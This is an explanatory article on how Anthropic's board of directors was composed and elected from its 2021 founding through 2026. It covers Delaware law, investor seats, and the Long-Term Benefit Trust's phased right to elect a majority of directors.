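# Changes in Anthropic's board of directors from founding to 2026

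## How directors are elected at a company like Anthropic

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence, including the Claude models. Seven people founded it in 2021, and it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its board of directors at first consisted of founders and people with links to its early funders. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) had now chosen most of the directors. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

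Between Anthropic's founding and 2026, the board gained seats, some seats changed hands and some were vacant at times. A few rules of American corporate law and one arrangement unique to Anthropic explain most of these changes.

### What a board does

Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. The state's *General Corporation Law* places the business of every such corporation under the direction of a board. Directors meet periodically and leave the daily work to managers. Anthropic says that its board selects and oversees the leadership team, above all the chief executive, and that those leaders hire and manage everyone else.

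The board still makes the larger decisions. At startups, these are hiring and firing executives, approving big budget items, and initiating a sale of the company, an issue of new shares, a stock market listing or a liquidation (Ewens and Malenko, 2025, *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*). Some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*.

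Directors act by voting. Unless the company's documents set another rule, a majority of the directors must attend for a meeting to be valid, and a majority of those present decides. A single director can argue and ask questions but cannot give orders. A board majority could, in principle, replace Anthropic's chief executive, co-founder Dario Amodei, so whoever elects most of the directors chooses the people who hold that power.

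### Who elects the directors

Stockholders elect the directors. Common stock, the basic form of ownership, usually carries one vote per share, according to Saylor Academy's *Rules and Rights of Common and Preferred Stock*. Without other arrangements, a person with more than half the votes can normally fill every seat.

A company can depart from this in its certificate of incorporation (the charter), a public document filed with the state. Delaware lets a charter give the holders of any class or series of stock the right to elect one or more directors of their own. Where one class elects a director, under the Delaware Code only that class can vote the director out without cause, meaning without having to show misconduct or a similar ground. This holds even if the other stockholders own 99% of the company. The rule matters at Anthropic because by October 2026 one class of its stock consisted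 of a single share.

A director serves until a successor takes over, or until the director resigns or loses a removal vote. A director can resign by sending the company a written notice or an email. When a director leaves, the right to elect someone to that seat stays with the same shareholders, such as the preferred holders. The bylaws, a company's internal rules, normally set the number of seats. If the charter fixes the number, the company has to amend the charter to change it.

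### Preferred shares and the investors' seat

Founders and employees of a startup usually hold common stock, while outside investors tend to buy preferred stock. Preferred holders are paid before common holders when the company issues dividends or when it closes and sells its assets. The University of Miami School of Law's *Preferred Stock* describes the textbook version, in which preferred shares have no vote.

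Startups often depart from the textbook rule that common shareholders can vote for directors and preferred shareholders cannot. Anthropic had preferred shares with votes, and it also has common shares without them, called Class N. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its share offering, Class N stock is held mainly by business partners and differs from the Class A stock on sale to the public only in voting and conversion.

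A startup raises money in rounds, and in each round it sells a new series of preferred stock, lettered in order (Series A, Series B and so on). Each round reduces existing shareholders' fraction of the company. It also gives new investors leverage to ask for things such as a board seat, since they can set terms before they hand over the money.

Ewens and Malenko argue that investors seek board seats because their votes and contracts let them block a deal but not start one. An investor who wants to sell the company or list it on a stock exchange needs the board to act.

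Ewens and Malenko studied 7,780 venture-backed startups from 2002 to 2017. The average board had 4.5 members: about two from venture capital firms, 1.7 executives and 0.8 independent directors with no ties to either side. Control shifted toward investors over successive financing rounds. Founders and executives held most of the seats at 47% of companies at the first financing, but by the fourth, venture capitalists held most of them at 62%. Many companies went through a stage in between when neither side had a majority and an independent director could break the tie. Ewens and Malenko argue that this arrangement reassures both sides, because neither can later use the board against the other.

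At the close of its Series C in 2023, Anthropic created one board seat for the Series C and later investors to fill, and planned for the Trust to elect a majority of the board. In Ewens and Malenko's data, venture capitalists controlled the board after the second round at 60% of startups that first raised money in 2003, but at only about 25% of those that first did so in 2013. Capital became easier to find over that period, and a company with plenty of willing investors can offer them less control. That may be part of why Anthropic's investors accepted a single seat, though this is an inference from the general pattern.

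The investors may also have received more power than one seat suggests. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) points to a clause in earlier versions of the charter. For certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement, the board needed the approval of either the investors' director or at least 61% of the directors. Three votes on a board of five are only 60%, so a bare majority could not approve one of those matters if the investors' director objected. The clause was no longer in the charter by October 2026, although loops thinks the unpublished agreement probably still gives that director some powers.

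### A public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a kind of for-profit company that Delaware has allowed since 2013. Its charter has to name at least one benefit to people other than its stockholders. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may weigh the interests of workers, customers or the public only so far as doing so serves the stockholders financially. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of the people the company materially affects and the benefit named in its charter.

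Anthropic's prospectus describes that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity." The wording has changed once. The software developer Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement."

The duty binds directors only loosely. Another part of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* treats directors as having met it if their balancing decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Members of the public cannot sue over the balance. Stockholders can, but only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

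Anthropic itself wrote in 2023 that the public benefit corporation form lets directors consider the public's interests but leaves them answerable only to stockholders, who still elect them and can remove or sue them. If directors' incentives come from the people who elect them, one remedy is to have someone else elect them.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust has up to five trustees, who choose some of Anthropic's directors but do not sit on the board. Their power comes from a special class of shares, the Class T stock, which Anthropic created at the close of its Series C and which only the Trust holds. The stock gives the Trust the right to elect and remove certain directors (at first one of five, with more to follow in stages) and to receive advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed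 the arrangement, calls the stock's financial claim very small, and the 2026 prospectus gives it no economic rights. Anthropic picked the first trustees. After that, the trustees were to elect their own successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Anthropic also describes the Trust as an adviser to the board and management, but its binding power is to elect and remove directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

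A trust-elected director is one the Trust chose through its Class T stock. These directors somewhat resemble the independents in Ewens and Malenko's startups, since neither the founders nor the investors pick them. But an independent director in an ordinary startup mediates between founders and investors, who both have money in the company, while the Trust exists to benefit people who may have none in it. Morley and colleagues say the Trust's legal purpose mirrors the company's.

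### Seats and the people in them

A board's authorized seats are all the places it has under the company's rules, including empty ones. The number of authorized seats can therefore be higher than the number of sitting directors, who are the people serving on a given day.

In a hypothetical company with seven authorized board seats, a trust has the right to elect four directors and the stockholders have the right to elect three. With every seat full, the trust's directors win 4–3 when the two groups disagree. If one of the trust's directors resigns, the same vote ties 3–3, and under Delaware's ordinary rule the motion fails because it lacks a majority of the directors present. The trust can still elect four directors, so it regains its majority as soon as it fills the empty seat.

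The example assumes that directors vote in blocs according to who elected them, but real directors need not. Every director owes duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and all its stockholders, regardless of who elected them. Still, the arithmetic matters when a document credits the Trust with "a majority". The 2026 prospectus, for instance, defines the Trust's share as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. This refers to seats, so it would remain true even if too many of the Trust's seats were vacant for its directors to outnumber the others.

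Ties also work differently at Anthropic, where the charter lets the chief executive break them if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. Delaware law permits this because it allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others. If the invented company had the same rule and its chief executive were one of the stockholders' three directors, the empty seat would turn their 4–3 defeat into a 3–3 tie, which he could break in their favor.

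### The three groups that elected Anthropic's board

Before the November 2026 offering, three groups elected directors at Anthropic. By October, the board had seven authorized seats, and loops shows how they were divided among the groups.

Holders of voting common stock elected the two common-elected directors, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and also a co-founder. Holders of voting preferred stock elected the one investor-elected director, whom loops identifies as Yasmin Razavi. The charter, as quoted in the post *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, calls these two groups holders of "Voting Common Stock" and "Electing Preferred Holders".

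The Trust had the right to elect the other four. Three trust-elected directors were serving in October 2026, and the fourth seat had been empty since May.

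## The first directors: founders and early investors, 2021 to 2023

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who were all directors in October 2026, had joined the board by the end of 2023, before the Trust elected anyone. The fourth director at that time was Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, who left in 2024. It is fairly clear which shareholders backed the first three, but much less clear who elected Muehlhauser.

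### The Amodeis

Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, left OpenAI amid concerns over AI safety, according to The Currency's *The investors with a new way to win in Silicon Valley*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the original filing for its share offering, counts five other co-founders. Ben Mann is not among them, as Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, but Anthropic told the reporter that it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder. At least six people besides the Amodeis could therefore be called co-founders, and none of them was a director at the end of 2023.

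The siblings most likely held board seats because of their jobs. A chief executive normally sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, as president, was the other founder responsible for the whole company. Having two executives on the board was also close to the average of 1.7 among the startups that Ewens and Malenko studied. Giving every founder a seat would have made a board of seven or eight before any investor joined.

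The other founders could still vote their common shares when a seat elected by common stockholders came up, and the siblings had no special voting stock to protect their seats. In 2026, Anthropic prepared to give its co-founders shares with extra votes, which would give its leaders such power for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. An unpublished voting agreement between Anthropic's shareholders may have protected the siblings instead. At startups, these agreements commonly oblige shareholders to vote for particular people, such as whoever is chief executive.

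It is less certain that both seats belonged to the common stockholders as early as 2023. The two common-elected directors that loops counts are on the seven-seat board of October 2026. The board described in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, which is based on the charter as of June 2024, has only five seats. The Trust would eventually elect three directors, and the preferred holders and common stockholders would elect the other two. If each group elected one, the common stockholders could keep two directors permanently only if the board grew, as it later did.

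The simplest reading is that common stockholders elected both Amodeis in 2023, and that one of the two seats was due to pass to the Trust. This is an inference, and other arrangements would also fit, such as all the stockholders voting together on one of the siblings.

### Tallinn and the Series A

Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor and co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million Series A in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. Dario Amodei said at the time that Anthropic expected to focus on research in the near term.

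The investor who leads a funding round often asks for a board seat or for the right to attend meetings as an observer, who usually receives the same papers as the directors but cannot vote. Tallinn was not a director at the end of 2023. It remains unclear whether he had been one earlier or had attended as an observer. His role in the financing does not settle the question, since an investor can lead a round without becoming a director.

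The Series A investors had some power that did not depend on a board seat. Under the charter that *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines, stockholders could agree to change the Trust's special rights in one of two ways. The first required separate majorities of the founders' voting common stock, the Series A stock and the rest of the voting preferred stock. The second required 75% of all votes, regardless of share class. Both thresholds were due to rise later. The Series A holders could therefore block the first route but not necessarily the second. Tallinn could block the first route alone only if he owned enough of the Series A.

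### Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, before joining Open Philanthropy in 2015. He later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy.

He was on Anthropic's board by the autumn of 2023, but his starting date is less clear. When Anthropic announced in May 2024 that he was stepping down, Daniela Amodei thanked him for helping the company through its "first phase of growth", which suggests that he had served for some time. She did not say when he joined, and the announcement does not identify the shareholders who elected him.

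Some evidence suggests that his seat was connected with the early investors. Moskovitz, who invested in the Series A, was also Open Philanthropy's main funder. Anthropic also reserved the seat it created in 2023 for Series C and later investors, so holders of earlier preferred stock may already have had their own director.

Neither point is strong evidence. A director's employer does not determine who elected him, and the founders could just as well have used common stock to elect an outsider they trusted. The stockholders might also have chosen him jointly, which is how startups often fill an independent seat.

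The plan for the five-seat board is better evidence of who would later control the seat than of who controlled it originally. The Trust already had the right to one seat in 2023 and was due to gain two more. If the preferred and common stockholders were to keep one seat each, the two passing to the Trust were probably Muehlhauser's and one of the Amodeis'.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's Series B in 2022. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of his senior colleagues, also invested, and Tallinn put in more money. The round raised $580 million, slightly more than the Series A and the Series C combined.

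FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and none of the four directors who served at the end of 2023 came from it. By then, an investor could own a large part of Anthropic without having any say over its board, because *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* provided for non-voting preferred stock. The certificate does not identify the holders of that stock. If FTX's shares were of this kind, FTX could not vote for any director. Even with voting shares, it would have needed a right to a seat or enough support from other shareholders to win one.

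### Razavi and the Series C

The next lead investor, the venture capital firm Spark Capital, did get a board seat. In May 2023 Anthropic announced that it had raised $450 million in a Series C led by Spark, and that Yasmin Razavi, a general partner there who focuses on growth-stage software companies, had joined the board "in connection with" the round.

Unlike at the time of its Series A, Anthropic now had a product, the AI assistant Claude, and it said it would use part of the money to expand what it sold to businesses. Startups that raise venture capital usually add a director like Razavi, a partner at the firm leading the round with a financial interest in the company's growth.

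The announcement did not say which shareholders had elected Razavi, but the timing fits the seat reserved for Series C and later investors, and loops lists her as the preferred holders' director in October 2026. That listing is an assumption, because the charter's term for this director, "Electing Preferred Director", is fully defined only in the unpublished voting agreement. No other director seems a likely candidate.

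When the Series C closed, Spark and the other investors in the round got a director, Razavi, and the Trust got its Class T stock, which carries the right to elect a growing share of the board. In its May announcement, Anthropic thanked its investors for supporting its work on new forms of governance and promised more details in the coming months. The company had been developing the Trust since its founding, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

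### What the investor-elected director could do

Like every director, Razavi had one vote. The best-known special power of her seat comes from a charter clause that requires either her approval or that of 61% of the directors for certain matters. The clause is missing from the September 2023 charter but appears in the March 2025 version, so Anthropic must have added it in between. Razavi may have had similar powers in 2023 under the unpublished investors' rights agreement.

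The clause counts only directors serving at the time, so its effect depends on how many seats are full. To act without the investor-elected director, the others would need four votes instead of three on a board of five, and five instead of four on a board of seven. With four or six directors, a simple majority is already 75% or 67%, so the clause makes no difference unless the vote is tied. In a tie, the chief executive's extra vote would bring the total to three votes out of five or four out of seven, both still below 61%.

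This could have limited the Trust as well as the founders. Three trust-elected directors on a full board of five could not have approved a listed matter alone. If replacing the chief executive was on the list, they would have needed Razavi or one of the Amodeis to agree. But the list was in the investors' rights agreement, and the charter stated only that such approval "may be required", so it is impossible to tell how much the clause restricted anyone in practice.

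Even without this clause, the charter of October 2026 gave the investor-elected director some influence over new shares. According to loops, a simple majority of the board could issue stock that the charter had already authorized. For certain kinds of stock, such as shares for a new employee option plan, anti-dilution provisions would take effect if the investor-elected director had not approved them. Such provisions usually let preferred holders convert their stock into more common shares than before. The director therefore could not block the new shares, but withholding approval could leave founders and employees with a smaller fraction of the company. These terms are common in startup charters, so Razavi may well have had this power from the beginning.

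### Google and Amazon

Most of the companies that invested in Anthropic in 2023 did not get a board seat. Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures and Zoom Ventures took part in the Series C. Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023), a notice from Spark's law firm, also lists Menlo Ventures. Amazon became a major investor later that year. The Currency describes Razavi as the only outside investor on the board.

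The amount an investor provided did not determine whether it got a director. Spark had led a round in which the company agreed to create a seat, and investors in that and later rounds shared the right to fill it. Google also develops AI models that compete with Claude, so a director from Google would have had a conflict of interest in many of the board's decisions.

For a while, outsiders could not tell how much formal power Amazon and Google had at Anthropic. In 2024, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the safety practices of AI developers, warned that the two companies might control a large fraction of Anthropic's shares, which could make it easy for investors to assemble the supermajority needed to overrule the Trust.

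It has since become public that neither Amazon nor Google holds voting shares. The charter also excludes non-voting preferred stock from the count when stockholders vote on changing the Trust's special rights, which answers much of the concern about their influence. They could not use their shares to elect or remove a director, though they might still influence Anthropic in other ways, such as by setting conditions on further investment.

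### The board at the end of 2023

Four people were on the board as 2023 ended.

| Director | Position | Probably elected by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic | Common stockholders | Inferred from the division of seats in October 2026 |
| Daniela Amodei | President and co-founder of Anthropic | Common stockholders | Same inference |
| Yasmin Razavi | General partner at Spark Capital | Series C and later preferred investors | Creation of the seat at the Series C, and the division of seats in October 2026 |
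| Luke Muehlhauser | Head of AI governance and policy grantmaking at Open Philanthropy | Unclear | Early investors, common stockholders or a joint vote are all possible |

The board had five authorized seats, and the Trust had the right to fill the fifth. Vox had reported that the Trust would do so in the autumn of 2023, and AI Lab Watch later complained that Anthropic had not said whether this had happened. The Trust did not make its first appointment until May 2024, when it chose the software executive Jay Kreps. An undated profile by The Information states that the Trust "controls one of the board's five seats", which would accurately describe the Trust's rights even while the seat was empty.

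On a full board of five, Razavi, Muehlhauser and a trust-elected director could have outvoted the Amodeis 3–2. With one seat vacant, Razavi and Muehlhauser could at most force a tie, which Dario Amodei could usually have broken if the charter already gave the chief executive a tie-breaking vote.

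## The 2023 schedule for a trust-elected majority

The seat that was empty at the end of 2023 was the first of three that Anthropic had promised to the Trust. The Trust would elect one of the five directors, then two, then three, a majority. Under the charter, the increases depended partly on dates and partly on how much money the company raised. By November 2024, Anthropic had raised enough to give the Trust the right to elect a majority, two and a half years before the final deadline.

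### From a committee to the Class T stock

The plan for an outside body to fill a board seat dates from Anthropic's first funding round. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its 2021 Series A documents had provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company tested and improved the legal design with outside lawyers. The board spent a year searching for and interviewing candidates before it chose the first five trustees.

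The Trust replaced the committee when Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), a profile by a company that collects data on private shares, lists 1,000 Class T shares and roughly 760 million shares of other common stock. The Class T shares would have almost no effect on an ordinary vote, but they are the only shares that vote to fill the Trust's seats.

### What set off each increase

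The Trust's stock gave it the right to elect one director from the start. Morley and colleagues give one as the initial number and mention time and fundraising only for the increases to two and three. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the Trust planned to use this right in September 2023, about eight months before it did.

The charter's name for the day on which the Trust gains its third seat is the "Final Phase-In Date". A reader's comment on *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the definition. It is the earlier of two dates:

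- the close of business on May 24, 2027
- eight months after the date on which the board determines that Anthropic has achieved $6 billion in "Total Funds Raised"

Because the earlier date governs, raising money could only bring the Trust's third seat forward. If Anthropic had never reached $6 billion, the Trust would still have gained that seat in May 2027. That deadline is exactly four years after May 24, 2023, when Notice.co says the Series C was announced. It also matches Anthropic's public promise of a trust-elected majority within four years. Some later commentary put the deadline in September 2027, apparently counting from Anthropic's article about the Trust, published four months after the funding round.

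The eight months ran from a decision by the board. As the dates below show, the board probably made that decision in March 2024, before the Trust had elected anyone, so the directors who made it would have been the Amodeis, Razavi and Muehlhauser. A reluctant board might have delayed the decision, but it could not have pushed the date past May 2027.

The trigger for the Trust's second seat is less clear. In May 2024, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported that the Trust's share would rise to two of five directors that July and to three in November. The article drew on Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, and a copy of the company's incorporation documents. It linked both increases to fundraising milestones that Anthropic had already passed, so the second seat also depended on fundraising rather than a fixed date. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*,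 written the following month from the charter, gives the same two dates. Neither account gives the dollar figure for the second seat or the length of any waiting period.

| Seats the Trust could fill | When the right arose | What triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 2023, at the close of the Series C | Creation of the Class T stock |
| Two of five | July 2024 | A funding milestone of unknown size |
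| Three of five | November 2024 | Eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion |

### Checking the dates against the funding rounds

If the Trust gained its third seat in November 2024, the board must have made its $6 billion determination about eight months earlier, in March 2024. Anthropic's fundraising fits that date well. The table below adds up the largest sums reported by the spring of 2024, leaving out some smaller investments.

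| Source of money | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2021 | $124 million | $124 million |
| Series B, 2022 | $580 million | $704 million |
| Series C, May 2023 | $450 million | $1.15 billion |
| Two Asian telecom companies, August 2023 | $100 million | $1.25 billion |
| Amazon, September 2023 | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Google, by May 2024 | About $2 billion | About $4.5 billion |
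| Amazon, March 2024 | $2.75 billion | About $7.25 billion |

The Google figure is an estimate based on TIME's report that Amazon and Google together invested some $6 billion, of which Amazon's two payments account for $4 billion. Even if Google had paid everything before March, Anthropic would have had only about $4.5 billion without Amazon's second payment. TIME also reported a slightly higher total of $7 billion raised over the previous year. Adding all of that to the first three rounds and subtracting Amazon's March payment still leaves only about $5.4 billion. The March payment therefore most likely carried Anthropic past $6 billion, and eight months from late March is late November.

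Notice.co's profile of Anthropic can serve as a rough check. It lists a Series D of about $5.5 billion that closed on January 28, 2024 and was announced on March 28. Eight months after the January date is late September, which is too early, but eight months after the March date is again late November. The profile's amounts deserve some caution because they are the number of shares multiplied by a price per share, which for the Series B gives almost $1 billion, far above the $580 million that Anthropic raised. Still, by these figures the company also crossed $6 billion during the Series D.

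The charter's definition of "Total Funds Raised" remains uncertain. It might leave out some kinds of investment or count money that investors had promised but not yet paid. The match between the March payment and the November date suggests that the board counted money roughly as it came in.

Amazon announced another $4 billion investment on November 22, 2024, within days of the Trust gaining its third seat. The timing was a coincidence, because the eight-month wait meant that money arriving in November could not have triggered a right that began the same month.

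The same method gives only guesses for the date of the second milestone. If the waiting period was also eight months, Anthropic reached the milestone in November 2023, when it had raised at least $2.5 billion. If the wait was four months, a single determination in March 2024 could have led to both the second and third seats.

### Whose seats the Trust would take

The Trust's first seat was new, but the next two had to come from other shareholders. Outside observers discussing the plan in 2024 understood that the Trust would take over Muehlhauser's seat and Daniela Amodei's. One of them had a weak impression that Open Philanthropy could choose who held Muehlhauser's seat until then. That would explain how he came to be on the board, but the observer gave no source.

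The charter is consistent with the account of the two seats, because it left the common stockholders only one seat after the final step. Dario Amodei was the obvious choice to keep that seat, since the chief executive can break ties only while he is a director.

Daniela Amodei did not leave the board in November 2024, and she did not have to until she had a successor. If her seat passed to the Trust, the trustees could have replaced her at any time from then on, and the common stockholders could no longer have voted her out without cause. In 2026, one of the outside observers still believed that the seat had passed to the Trust and that the Trust had never replaced her, but admitted having no clear source.

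As of October 2026, loops lists her as a director elected by the common stockholders. They may have regained a second seat when the board grew, so both accounts could be right.

According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the second step also required Anthropic, from July 2024, to give the Trust five calendar days' notice, so that it could intervene, before selling or transferring stock that carried half or more of the total votes. The post favors a threshold of 2% but acknowledges uncertainty about the drawbacks for the company. With two directors out of five, the Trust could have done little in those five days except object and try to persuade a third director. From November, it could in principle have filled three seats and stopped the sale, if the matter came before the board.

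### Why the Trust's power grew in stages

Anthropic said it was phasing the Trust in because the structure was an experiment, and a gradual start left time to correct mistakes before the Trust controlled the board. The company also thought that a young business often works best with simple governance and few parties to consult, and that checks on a company's leaders become more important as it matures and affects more people outside it.

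The second reason is externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Unlike customers and suppliers, members of the public harmed by a dangerous model cannot bargain with Anthropic. Dario Amodei told TIME that markets handle many things very well but that AI could cause harm they do not account for, such as threats to national security or damage to the economy. If those harms grow as the models become more powerful, a board that answers mainly to investors becomes a bigger problem over time.

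Morley and colleagues put more weight on how new the Trust was, calling it "a kind of modest experiment." To balance flexibility with commitment, they wrote, the Trust should be fairly easy to change while nobody had experience with it, and become harder to change as experience accumulated and the technology grew more powerful.

These reasons help explain why the schedule depended on fundraising. The designers could not easily define in a charter when the company had become powerful, but training larger AI models takes a great deal of money, so the total raised is a reasonable stand-in. The schedule also meant that the Trust would gain seats as Anthropic became more dependent on large investors. Daniel Colson, who ran the AI Policy Institute, a research group, worried about that dependence. He told TIME that if the money ran short, the board's duties might lead it to consider whether it had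 to accept a big technology company as a partner.

The fundraising trigger worked less well for the goal of learning slowly. Under the calendar schedule, Anthropic would have had four years to see how the Trust behaved before the Trust could elect a majority, but in practice it had about 18 months. The Trust's first director joined in May 2024, and the Trust gained the right to elect a majority that November, so Anthropic had only six months of experience with a single trust-elected director to learn from.

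The slow start may have reassured investors in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. Israel told TIME that Anthropic's investors and clients spent that weekend asking whether the same could happen to them. He answered that it could not, mainly because even trust-elected directors have legal duties to Anthropic's stockholders, whereas OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. A simpler reason at the time was that the Trust had the right to fill only one of five seats and had not yet filled it.

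### How hard it was to change the plan

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes to the Trust or its rights. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders could impose one without the trustees. Until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on a change without the stockholders.

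That last route closed in November 2024. The lawyers do not explain why it had a time limit. A plausible reason is that trustees who can choose most of the directors could fill the board with people who agree with them, then use that board to enlarge the trustees' powers without asking any stockholder.

Both of the stockholder votes that can bypass the trustees became harder to win in November 2025, a year after the final step.

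| Who must agree | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' voting common stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| Series A stock | A majority | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| Or: all voting shares together | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Stockholders who wanted to protect the Trust thus needed more than 25% of all votes to defeat the single combined vote before November 2025, but only a little over 15% afterward. The requirement for the Series A holders hardly changed. Israel also told TIME that Series B stock, much of which FTX originally bought, carries no votes, so FTX's large investment gave it no say over the board, and those shares do not count toward these totals, whoever owns them now.

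Anthropic told the public that the required supermajorities would increase as the Trust's power phased in, but in the charter they rise only once, a year after the phase-in is complete. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* calls the public description odd and misleading if it refers to the charter. Anthropic may have meant the unpublished trust agreement, although Morley and colleagues write that the charter and the trust's other documents all use the same set of amendment procedures.

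To change the charter's provisions on Class T stock, Anthropic also needs the approval of at least 75% of the board, which means four directors on a full board of five. The Trust's second seat therefore gave its directors enough votes to block changes to those provisions that would weaken the Trust, although the other three directors could still outvote them 3–2 on ordinary matters.

This protection depends on the Trust filling its seats. After Muehlhauser left, the board had four members, of whom the Trust had elected only Jay Kreps. The other three made up exactly 75% of the sitting directors. They could have approved a change over Kreps's objection if the charter's percentage refers to sitting directors, but would have needed his vote if it refers to all five authorized seats.

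Perhaps none of these votes would have been enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* points to another clause that seems to prevent Anthropic from taking power away from the Class T stock while the stock exists, and only the Trust can choose to convert it. The post says this reading seems too strong and is probably a misunderstanding. loops reached a similar conclusion about the charter of September 2026, under which converting the stock requires both the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. In that case, any way for stockholders to override the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was not public when loops wrote.

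Some of the early suspicion about these rules faded. The lawyers' article mentions that Anthropic and some of its larger stockholders can "enforce" the Trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that its author at first saw this as a possible way to control the trustees. Someone independent later told the author that it was a normal feature of Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the rules. The author had not verified this, but had also tentatively come to think that the voting requirements were reasonable.

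### The charter after the last step

The schedule had ended by March 2025, the date of a later version of the charter that outside readers have examined. That version required the same stockholder votes to override the Trust as the June 2024 version. The most notable addition since 2023, the 61% clause, did not change the Trust's right to elect three directors.

The schedule had one other weakness. Three directors would no longer be a majority if the board grew beyond five seats. If Anthropic had added two seats for other shareholders to fill, the Trust would have had only three of seven. It needed the right to a fourth seat to keep its majority, and it had a fourth seat by the time the board reached seven seats in 2026.

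### A right the Trust did not have to use

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust "will elect a majority of the board within 4 years". The Class T stock gives the Trust the authority to do so, but the known parts of the charter do not require the trustees to fill a seat by a certain date or to replace a director they inherited.

At the end of 2024, the Trust could fill three of the five seats but had elected only one director, Kreps, to a board with four members. By January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had become a trustee, the company had publicly credited the Trust with only two appointments, those of Kreps and Reed Hastings. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board, 17 months after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority and more than a year before the 2027 deadline.

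Part of the explanation may be that the Trust itself was short of trustees. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, stepped down as a trustee in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 for a government job. In June 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* called it concerning that the Trust had replaced neither of them and had not filled Muehlhauser's seat on the board. The three remaining trustees were then responsible for finding two new trustees as well as new directors.

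The trustees may also have had less freedom than the charter suggests. loops notes that the Trust appears to be a party to the unpublished voting agreement among Anthropic's shareholders, which could commit the Trust to choosing directors in a particular way. There is no evidence that it does, but outsiders could not rule it out without seeing the agreement.

The Trust's rights over a board seat can have some effect even if it doesn't use them. Anthropic argued that the Trust would improve decisions by making most directors accountable to it, and a director can feel accountable to someone who has never used the power to remove them. If the Trust did control Daniela Amodei's seat from November 2024, she had a reason to consider the trustees' views even though they had not elected her. While Muehlhauser's old seat was empty, however, the trustees had no director there to influence, and the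 Trust had one vote fewer than it could have had.

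## 2024: Jay Kreps arrives and Luke Muehlhauser leaves

On May 29, 2024, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Jay Kreps, the co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent, to the board. TIME reported that he was the first director the Trust had elected. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that Luke Muehlhauser was stepping down. Kreps almost certainly took a different seat from Muehlhauser's, though some readers assumed he was Muehlhauser's replacement because the board had four members both before and after the change.

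### Why the Trust chose Kreps

Anthropic gave mostly commercial reasons for Kreps's appointment. It said that his experience building and scaling technology companies would help it prepare for its "next phase of growth", and that his knowledge of data infrastructure and open-source software would help it make products for its growing number of business customers. Daniela Amodei praised his record of serving customers and leading fast-growing teams, and added that he was committed to responsible AI.

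Neil Buddy Shah, who chaired the Trust and ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, gave similar reasons for the choice. He expected Kreps to guide Anthropic "through the scale that is to come" while upholding its commitment to safe and trustworthy AI. Kreps spoke of expanding the business and raising standards for responsible deployment. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned any earlier work by him on AI safety.

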